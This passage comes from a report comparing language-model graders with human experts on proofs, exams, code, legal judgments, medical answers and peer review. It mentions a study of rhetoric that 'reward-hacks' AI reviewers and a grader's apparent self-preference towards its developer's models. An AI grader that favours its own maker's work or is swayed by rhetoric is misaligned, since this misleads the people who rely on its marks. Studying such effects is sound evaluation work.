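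The table gives results for seven of the models, averaged over repeated attempts. In each cell, the first figure is with the reference material and the second is without it.

| Model | Weighted kappa with experts | Mean signed difference (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 / 0.40 | −0.6 / −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 / 0.44 | +1.0 / −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 / 0.37 | +1.4 / +1.6 |
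| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 / 0.46 | +1.5 / −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 / 0.45 | +1.9 / −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 / 0.37 | +1.9 / −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 / 0.04 | +3.1 / +0.8 |

With the reference material, 18 of the 20 model versions marked too high on average, while 11 of 14 marked too low without it. A mark scheme lists the steps a grader should look for, and Ospanov and colleagues found that small models tended to award most of the points on each line of it. Some of these models agreed better with the experts without any reference material.

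The researchers made each flawed solution by altering the correct one, so it closely resembled the reference, which probably made the models more lenient. Because nearly every solution follows the official method, the test also can't show how models grade unfamiliar methods.

Reference material did help the stronger graders. When Ospanov and colleagues averaged 16 attempts, the best kappa was 0.69 with reference material (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 0.53 without it (GPT-5 mini). Some of that difference comes from access to the mark scheme rather than mathematical ability. The experts' marks followed the scheme, and a grader without it has no way to determine how many points to deduct for a particular gap.

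The published kappa between the two experts, 0.76, is probably too low. Judging by the other published figures for the spread of the marks and the size of the disagreements, it should have been about 0.89, the same as their Pearson correlation. That would put 0.69 further below the experts' agreement than the published kappa suggests. The average error shows the gap more clearly. The experts' marks for a solution differed by 0.62 points on average, while the best models were about 1.2 points away from the human mark.

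Ospanov and colleagues also had models argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. The test used only six problems and 48 solutions, so small differences between models or methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### How close are the strongest models?

Models do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models on IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, without reference solutions. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. The models scored between 77% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 88% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), compared with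 50% for guessing.

The smaller models did worse mainly because they were too lenient. They accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often than the two leading models did, but rejected sound proofs at nearly the same rate. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, invented a missing part of the argument and then accepted the proof, as the grader in the example did. Naik and colleagues made use of this habit with a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

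No single prompt caught every error. In a sample of 140 flawed proofs, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 108 with the strictest prompt, and in 137 with at least one of 12 different prompts. GPT-5 mini had identified the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of its explanations. The prompts had been tuned on these same proofs, and individual prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs. For grading, Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 judgments from a different mix of prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 76% to 85%.

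Some prompts can make strong models too harsh. One that demanded a strict check of every step lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, because the model rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss that another part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The figures may also slightly exaggerate leniency, because the researchers counted only proofs with full marks as correct. A model that accepted a proof worth 6 out of 7 was therefore marked wrong.

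A reference solution can make up for a weaker model. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave models a correct solution but no mark scheme, and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the models agreed with the experts' verdicts as follows:

| Grader | Same verdict as the experts | Kappa | Cost of 200 proofs |
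|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The differences between the four models are within the margin of error, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 85% over four runs. Still, the two cheap models were no worse than the expensive ones, whereas small models in Naik and colleagues' study trailed the leaders when they weren't given a solution. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did rank the proofs slightly better, with rank correlations of about 0.71, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models.

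Human judges also disagree about whether proofs are right. Ospanov and colleagues cite 90% agreement between judges on a different collection of proofs. The leading models of spring 2026 were therefore probably not far behind a second human judge at passing or failing olympiad proofs with a known solution. But they still made serious mistakes. When Grayzel passed only the proofs that three cheap models all accepted, the experts had failed about one in seven of them.

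The problem is worse in research mathematics, where problems often have no reference solution and most attempted proofs may be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are sound, and a grader correctly judges 88% of the sound proofs and 88% of the flawed ones. It would accept 88 sound proofs and 108 flawed ones, so most of the proofs it accepts would be wrong.

Small checks by experts confirm that model graders accept too much at this level. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from current research, which are intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model grader had accepted and agreed with it on 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model had written the proofs. The grader also rejected some proofs for imprecisions that people would have ignored.

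*GTBench* (2026) covers graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Agreement between its human experts averaged a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.50 between the experts and the model grader. The model grader accepted 36% of the answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while the experts accepted 21%. The model grader seemed particularly lenient towards short, plausible proofs that were wrong.

Models have also begun to settle open research problems, so there are more new proofs to check. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, so nobody has to rely on a grader's opinion. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original one. Most proofs are in ordinary language, and Naik and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that ambiguities still made automatic translation into formal language difficult. Formal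 checking is also of little use for marking students' work, because a proof with one small mistake fails and gets no partial credit.

None of these grading studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which can prove much harder theorems. Those models may also be much better graders, but the comparison between Deep Think and o3 is a reason to test grading separately from proving.

### Handwritten examinations

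Ordinary exam questions are easier to grade than olympiad proofs, because most students use methods that the examiners expected. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, mark 1,752 handwritten scripts from the June 2026 mathematics entrance exam for engineering students at UCLouvain in Belgium.

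For each question, the model received a picture of the answer and a list of criteria, such as whether the student had used both the positive and the negative square root. It decided whether the answer met each criterion, and ordinary software added up the points. The last column below shows how often an examiner would have matched the human verdicts by passing everyone or failing everyone, whichever matched more often.

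| Exam (scripts) | Pearson correlation | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute error | Same pass or fail verdict | One verdict for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (435), out of 40 | 0.97 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 92% | 63% |
| Analysis (437), out of 50 | 0.94 | +0.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 66% |
| Algebra (438), out of 20 | 0.94 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 89% | 61% |
| Trigonometry (442), out of 20 | 0.92 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 85% | 65% |

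Unlike the models that marked university essays, Gemini didn't compress the marks. In all four exams, the standard deviation of its marks was within 6% of the human one. The method may partly explain this, since a model that only answers yes or no can't default to a middling total. Schaus and Ronval didn't ask the same model for overall marks, which would have tested this explanation.

Human markers' mistakes caused some of the largest disagreements. In the marking software, the button for a fully correct answer could be right next to the button for a blank one, and markers occasionally clicked the wrong one. Students had reported mistakes that lowered their marks but not those that raised them, so the remaining errors made the human marks slightly too high.

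The study had only one set of human marks, so it doesn't show whether Gemini came as close to them as a second person would have. Schaus also developed the grading software.

Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, did have two people mark the same work. They used GPT-5.1 to mark short tests in two undergraduate courses at another Belgian university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The model had a full solution and a detailed marking key, and it gave each answer a mark out of 10 five times. For six questions, pairs of experienced markers each marked 30 answers by hand and 30 while looking at GPT-5.1's marks and reasons.

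Markers working by hand had an average weighted kappa of 0.82 with each other. Markers who could see GPT-5.1's marks had an average kappa with the model of 0.83 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers combined its five marks. The model's kappas are inflated because people tend to stay close to a mark they have already seen. But people who marked by hand also differed from GPT-5.1 by about as much as from each other, typically by one point out of 10. This is good evidence that the model agreed with human markers about as well as they agreed with each other, at least on short questions with a detailed key.

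In about 3% of comparisons, GPT-5.1's mark differed from the human mark by more than the two human markers ever differed from each other. Disagreement among the model's five marks didn't reliably identify these cases, so Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had a person check every mark.

### Errors of reading and errors of judgment

A model can mark a handwritten answer wrongly because it misreads the writing or because it misjudges the mathematics. To tell these errors apart, researchers could type out the same answers and have the model mark both versions. Errors that disappeared in the typed version would be reading errors. Neither Belgian study did this, but both found clear cases of misjudged mathematics.

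In the Brussels tests, an early marking key gave 4 points for "factoring correctly". GPT-5.1 awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. It also looked for expressions that seemed right, and sometimes gave full marks when an intermediate result resembled the final answer. The researchers reduced these errors by splitting the key into smaller steps and telling the model to ignore steps without sound reasoning. The human markers didn't always follow the key either, and the model agreed least with them on a question where both had required a step that wasn't in it.

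Schaus and Ronval also tested GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model. Its marks were close to people's in geometry but 4.9 points out of 50 too high on the analysis exam. When a long calculation contained a subtle error, the model tended to accept later steps because the formulas looked familiar. In trigonometry, its correlation with the human marks was only 0.77. Some of the errors there may have come from misreading, because a minus sign is easy to miss in dense handwriting. Others may have occurred because students can write the same trigonometric expression in many correct ways.

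Gemini's inconsistency also probably came more from judging answers than from reading them. It marked the geometry exam four times and made the same decision every time in 97% of cases. Its decisions were least consistent on two criteria about whether a written geometric argument was sufficient, and usually more consistent on equations, coordinates and exact values.

Some reading errors come from scanning. Both systems crop the scan to the answer box, so the model doesn't receive any part of an answer that continues in the margin or on another page. Schaus and Ronval suggest having a person check scripts with an unexpected zero or a note pointing to another page.

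### School science answers

When grading school science, a model can give students credit for understanding an idea when they have only used the right vocabulary. According to the University of Georgia, Xiaoming Zhai and colleagues had Mixtral, an older open-weight model, mark written answers by middle school students. In one task, students had to show what happens to particles when heat energy reaches them. A good answer explains that particles move faster when hot and slower when cold.

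Mixtral followed keywords rather than the student's reasoning. When an answer mentioned a rise in temperature, it often credited the student with knowing that the particles would speed up, which a teacher couldn't conclude from the answer. Zhai calls this "over-inferring", and it is the same error as a grader filling a gap in a student's proof.

Mixtral's accuracy was 33.5% without human-written rubrics and just over 50% with them. Those figures are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable, but GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-5.1 sometimes took similar shortcuts in mathematics. Mixtral still relied on shortcuts when it was shown marked examples, especially when the examples gave marks without explaining them, so a teacher who supplies examples should include the reasons for each mark.

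## How well do models grade code, research and professional work?

Models can grade parts of a program that tests don't cover, and they can read far more professional work than experts have time for. When the question is narrow, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk, some models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Some also rank research papers about as well as one human reviewer.

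Models' overall marks are much less dependable. One version of a model can accept most of a set of papers and a later version can reject most of them. GPT-4o gave 85 points or more to three legal judgments that an examining committee had failed.

### What tests leave for a grader

A programming teacher can check whether code works by running it on inputs with known outputs. These checks, called unit tests, cost almost nothing to run and normally give the same result every time. But they show only whether the code is correct on the inputs someone thought to test.

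Suppose students are asked to write a function that checks whether a list contains a duplicate. One student's program slowly compares every item with every other item and has meaningless variable names, but it passes all ten tests. Another student's program is fast and clear but doesn't handle empty lists, so it passes nine. The first program scores higher on the tests, but an instructor who also marked design and readability might well give the second a higher grade.

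A model grader adds little where tests already exist, and it can make mistakes that the tests would not. Pombal and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether its own code would pass its tests, and running the tests would have prevented all of its mistakes.

No test can settle whether code is readable, and people also agree less about it. In the studies that He and colleagues reanalysed, Krippendorff's alpha between people was 0.75 for whether a summary of some code covered its content, but only about 0.5 for whether it was concise or fluent. Agreement was only 0.23 among nine computer science students who rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. If that is roughly the reliability of one rater, a perfect grader's marks would correlate at about 0.48 with one student's marks and 0.85 with the average of all nine. A single instructor's opinion is therefore a poor standard for testing how well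 a model marks readability.

### Comparisons with instructors

Results from real courses vary widely. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) describes a system that combines unit tests with a language model that criticises the code and explains its marks. On 79 submissions from an engineering course, the system's average mark was 60, while the human graders' average was 81. The correlation between the two sets of marks was −0.18, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

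Qiu and colleagues point out that the system's marks and the graders' marks had similarly lopsided distributions, and suggest that both ranked the work in a similar order. But the distributions can't show that, because shuffling the marks at random among the students would leave them unchanged.

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) got much better results with a more elaborate system. Students in their machine-learning course worked in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code, text, results and charts. In a typical task, a student removes one input from a model, such as the number of bedrooms, then retrains the model and interprets the change in error. Several choices are reasonable and each leads to different numbers, so a fixed test can't check the interpretation.

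In their system, a model writes a rubric from the instructor's solution and then loosens any criterion that requires the instructor's own choices. The grader receives linked questions together, so it can judge later answers in light of the student's earlier choices. An instructor reviews both the rubric and the marks.

Two instructors separately marked 26 questions in each of five students' notebooks. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, and with GPT-4.1-mini at 0.87 and 0.84. This is encouraging, but five students is a very small sample, and the instructors had designed the system.

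A larger check used 171 old lab submissions that teaching staff had marked. The correlation between GPT-4.1's totals and the staff's ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across nine labs. In one lab it was 0.93, yet the two totals differed by an average of 26 points out of 130. The model ranked those students well, but its marks would have needed adjusting before use. Hajizada and colleagues report the size of such gaps but not whether the model was harsh or lenient.

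GPT-5 graded less consistently than the older GPT-4.1 in one study. Over five runs on the same homework, GPT-4.1 gave 65% of students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this mainly to temperature, which they could set to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5. They recommend GPT-4.1, but they didn't compare GPT-5's marks with human ones, so GPT-5 might still have been more accurate on average.

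One run over the class cost $2.41, while an instructor estimated that marking by hand would take about 10 hours. A person still has to review the marks, which reduces the saving, and Hajizada and colleagues didn't measure how long that takes.

Marking everything in one long chat caused problems with coding work, as it may have with the bioscience essays. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had GPT and Grok mark 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course. As the conversation grew, the models' standards drifted away from those of the human experts. The two models also disagreed substantially with each other, and combining their marks in simple ways didn't bring the results closer to the experts' marks.

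### Three judgments for a Polish examining committee

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts, sit an exam in which they read the facts of a case and write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Polish model Bielik write judgments for the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, and then GPT-4o marked them using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

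In each cell below, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Judgment by | Legal provisions (30) | Analysis of facts (30) | Language and style (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o would have passed them all. GPT-4o's marks were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were up to 29 points apart. More than three-quarters of the inflation in GPT-4o's marks came from legal provisions and facts. The committee found articles that didn't exist, real ones that didn't apply, and reasoning that contradicted itself. On language, GPT-4o's marks for the two larger models were close to the committee's. Karp and colleagues report that those models'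 judgments looked professional to the committee at first glance.

The experiment covered only three judgments, all written by models, and used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The committee knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher, but that wouldn't explain a missing article of law. None of the judgments deserved to pass, so the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would have recognised a good one. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did much better on the German law exams, where it didn't inflate marks overall.

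### Agreement with experts on professional tasks

AI developers also use models to grade other models' professional work, and some have checked those graders against experts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals compared a person's work with a model's without being told which was which, and took over an hour for each comparison. OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5.

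To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. If $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ the grader's, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three-quarters as large as a second expert's.

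Agreement was highest on work by weak models, where the better choice was usually obvious. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. They left out 12 of the 220 public tasks for practical reasons, such as the grader having no internet access and being able to run only Python. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

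HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test of medical answers, asks a narrower question. Physicians wrote the criteria, and the grader decides whether an answer meets each one. The usual measure of agreement is *macro F1*, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) also uses for Chinese medical answers. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for the criteria that an answer meets and one for those it doesn't:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

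$TP$ is the number of criteria that the grader and the physician both mark as met, and $TN$ is the number they both mark as unmet. $FP$ counts the criteria that only the grader marks as met, and $FN$ counts those that only the physician marks as met. If physicians mark 90% of criteria as met, a grader that marks every criterion as met agrees with them 90% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.47 because it never identifies an unmet criterion.

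*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.71 for the original grader, GPT-4.1, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. Its analysis suggests that the main limit on the score is disagreement between physicians rather than any weakness of the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, on 29,511 of these judgments. The model scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. A grader that usually sides with the majority can match individual physicians better than they match each other, so the higher score doesn't make the model a better judge of medicine than a doctor.

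The third test, *PaperBench* (2025), measures how well AI systems reproduce the results of published AI research. To check its grader, people judged whether attempts to replicate five papers met each small criterion in a rubric. Measured against these judgments, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. Because the human judgments were treated as correct, the score doesn't show whether a second expert would have done better than o3-mini.

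| Test | Model grader | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, agreement | GPT-5 | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| HealthBench, macro F1 | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| HealthBench, macro F1 | Gemma-4-31B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PaperBench, F1 | o3-mini | 0.83 | – |

Two graders can agree with physicians equally well and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* compared its scores for gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader. *MeditronFO*'s scores were 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians had agreed on, but higher on the full test, so adding or subtracting a constant couldn't make the two sets comparable.

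Physicians can also regain their lead on a different sample. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, checked graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders' macro F1 was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 for the physicians' agreement with each other.

### What yes-or-no criteria add and leave out

Splitting a judgment into small criteria can raise agreement in several ways. Two physicians who mark an answer out of 10 may both notice that it omits a warning, but one takes off one point and the other takes off four. A criterion worth a fixed number of points removes that difference. Both graders also know to check for the warning. Yes-or-no criteria may also reduce compression, as the results from the Belgian mathematics exams suggest.

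Adding up many answers also cancels some errors. Suppose a grader misjudges each criterion with probability $e$, whether the work meets it or not. If the work meets a share $m$ of $n$ equally weighted criteria, the expected score and its standard deviation are

$$e + (1-2e)m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

If a grader misjudges each criterion 15% of the time, the standard deviation of the score is 36 percentage points with one criterion and 8 with twenty. Adding criteria makes the score steadier, but the expected score remains 85% for perfect work and 15% for work that meets no criterion. Only a lower error rate moves those expected scores closer to 100% and 0%.

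The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. In *JHealthBench-L*, which had about twelve criteria per case, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. If the disagreements had been independent and the criteria equally weighted, the physicians' scores for a case would have differed by about 0.11 on average, but they differed by 0.235. Perhaps one physician was often stricter throughout a case, or the disagreements fell on criteria worth many points. The kappa shows that a yes-or-no question can still require a good deal of judgment.

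A grading criterion helps only if it is narrow. GPT-4o graded the Polish judgments on eight criteria, but one of them, worth 30 points, covered whether the judgment used laws that existed, were necessary and were applicable. Separate criteria could have covered whether each cited article exists, which a program can look up, and whether the judgment relies on the article that decides the case.

Criteria also miss whatever their writers didn't list. The notebook grader subtracts points for faults, and Hajizada and colleagues found that this steers rubrics towards faults that are easy to name, such as a bad data split rather than a shallow interpretation. Open-ended questions remained the main source of uncertainty. Grading from a list is also difficult when answers depend on each other. A student who makes one mistake and carries it correctly through three questions should lose points once,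 but a grader that checks each question separately may take them off three times.

A rubric that only adds points also cannot fail an answer for a single fatal error. In the Polish exam, a candidate who made a fundamental mistake failed regardless of points. With an additive rubric, a legal judgment that applied the wrong law could still pass on its structure, facts and language, and medical advice that recommended a dangerous dose could pass by meeting nineteen other criteria.

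### How high AI reviewers score research papers

Large AI conferences such as ICLR have several researchers review each paper and publish their scores, which provides thousands of human marks to compare with those of models. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models score 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, chosen to cover the full range of human scores. Each model used a standard prompt and a strict one. The human average was 4.8 out of 10.

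| Model | Difference from people, standard prompt | Difference, strict prompt | Rank correlation, standard prompt | Rank correlation, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +2.9 | +1.7 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +2.1 | 0.0 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

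The strict prompt lowered scores by 1.4 points on average but changed the order of the papers much less. With the standard prompt, three of the models gave absolute scores that were off by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Giving every paper a 4.8 would have been more accurate, with an error of about 1.5 points, judging by how Li and colleagues chose the papers.

Changing the version of a model can shift scores even more than changing the prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers for ICLR 2027 before the conference had decided on them. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, with a 3 or 4 favouring acceptance. On a sample of 24 papers, human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did so for 82% of the papers it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, for 12%.

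Guo also tried a prompt stating that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose to 92%. The two versions applied different standards for acceptance but largely agreed about which papers were better. Their rankings of 57 further papers had a correlation of 0.73.

The models also used a very narrow range of ratings, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 for people. Some models often gave low ratings even to papers that had won awards at major conferences. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 award-winning papers it didn't recognise, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 7 of the 12 it didn't recognise.

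### Do AI reviewers put papers in the right order?

Human reviewers agree only weakly about research papers, which limits how closely any grader can match their ratings. Across 36,464 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, Guo found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of two others. If reviewers' errors are independent, that correlation should equal $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rating and $R_2$ that of an average of two. That makes $R_1$ about 0.15 and $R_2$ about 0.26, so even a perfect grader's scores should correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.26} = 0.51$ with the average of two reviewers.

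Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44 on 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, compared with 0.14 for a third human reviewer. These differences are large, but chance could still explain each of them. The results are good evidence that these models rank papers at least about as well as one human reviewer, though that is a low standard.

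To get these rankings, Guo asked each model for the paper's percentile among all submissions. The 1–4 ratings would have hidden much of the order. On a set of ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol rated an accepted paper above a rejected one 49% of the time, with ties counted as half, which is no better than guessing. With percentiles, this rose to 66%.

Agreement with human scores also depends on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared a GPT, a Llama and a Qwen model on 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, and another's had a correlation of −0.01.

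Predicting the conference's decision is a stricter test, because the model has to choose a cutoff as well as rank the papers. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) used ICLR papers, half of which had been accepted. GPT-5.5 accepted 50% of them when given the text, 74% when given images of the pages, and 10% when working as an agent with access to both. Its ability to rank accepted papers above rejected ones hardly changed across the three setups.

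GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted 63% to 65% of decisions correctly. A simple statistical model that used features such as length and the number of figure references got 61% right, so understanding the science added little to the large models' accuracy. A small model that Konan and colleagues trained on past decisions got 68% right.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same papers, and each would have rejected about half of what the other accepted. From this, Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. All the models performed close to chance on papers with middling human scores, where committees most need help.

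Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that human review scores matched acceptance decisions better than AI scores did. They studied reviews that people had submitted to ICLR 2026, and a detector labelled about a fifth of these as AI-generated. When they compared a random accepted paper with a random rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. But most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human averages less noisy and the comparison less fair.

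Other measures can overstate how well a model grades. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports how close a reviewer's score for a paper is to the average of the other reviewers' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 on 504 papers, compared with 0.835 for human reviewers and 0.811 for GPT-5.5. However, the measure favors scores that fall within a narrow range. If the human reviewers were about as reliable as those in Guo's data, someone who gave every paper the average score without reading it would have reached about 0.90.

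### What the written reviews contain

AI reviewers seem better at commenting on papers than at scoring them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed the points that human and AI reviewers had raised about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 92% of the points made by the top-rated human reviewer of each paper were correct. The rate for three AI reviewers was 6 to 10 percentage points lower, but their points tended to be more significant. The AI reviews were limited to five points each, while the human reviews had no limit, so the AI reviewers may have left out trivial points.

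The AAAI conference gave every paper in its 2026 main track an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey participants rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. Reviewers also reported that the AI raised points a person would have trouble catching but missed others a person would probably have caught. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor problems.

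A long list of problems can lower a paper's score even when most of them are real. Guo had a third model rewrite the two Claude versions' criticisms in neutral language. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6 listed 12. The third model checked the criticisms of 30 papers against the papers themselves and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. The rater gave papers lower ratings based on the longer lists, even when it couldn't tell which version had written them or how that version had scored the paper. A reviewer who looks hard enough can find 27 weaknesses in nearly any paper, so the count is weak evidence of whether a paper deserves to be published.

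AI reviews of the same paper also resemble one another more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues found this in both wording and content when they had reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Guo's data imply a correlation of about 0.15 between two human reviewers. A second AI review therefore adds less new information than a second human review would, because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

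## What moves a model's mark besides the quality of the work?

The same work can get very different marks depending on which model grades it, how the author phrases it and what else the prompt contains. The choice of model often matters most. In one audit, two models' average marks for the same essays were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, and replacing a model with a newer version changed the average by up to 133 points. In another experiment, rewriting essays in slang lowered their marks by up to 1.9 points out of 10, although the researchers had told the models to ignore style. There is good evidence that these factors change marks, but much less evidence about why.

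### Twelve models and the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit covered 2,377 school essays, made up of the 977 Brazilian ones and 1,400 American ones from the ASAP collection. Twelve models marked each Brazilian essay three times, but only eleven of them marked the American essays, because the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means setting the hypotheses and tests before collecting data so that they can't be chosen to suit the results. The plan was made public only after data collection, so the only evidence of its date is Sunkavalli's own records.

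The 219-point gap was between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although their marks correlated about equally well with the human ones. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, but the gap doesn't depend on how good those marks were. If the sites' markers were too generous, every model would look too harsh by the same amount, and the gaps between models would stay the same.

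On the American essays, the two trained human markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. The highest and lowest of the eleven models' averages differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. Eleven models will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

How severely a model marked one set of essays poorly predicted how severely it marked another. The table shows how far the average marks of six of the models were from the human average, as a percentage of the scale.

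| Model | Brazilian essays | American essays |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest model on the Brazilian essays, but five models were harsher on the American ones. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, about 94% of pairs of models kept the same order of severity in Portuguese, but only about 78% did in English. Asking for one overall mark instead of five raised some models' Brazilian averages and lowered others', by as much as 140 points.

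### New versions and repeated marking

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of five models on the Brazilian essays:

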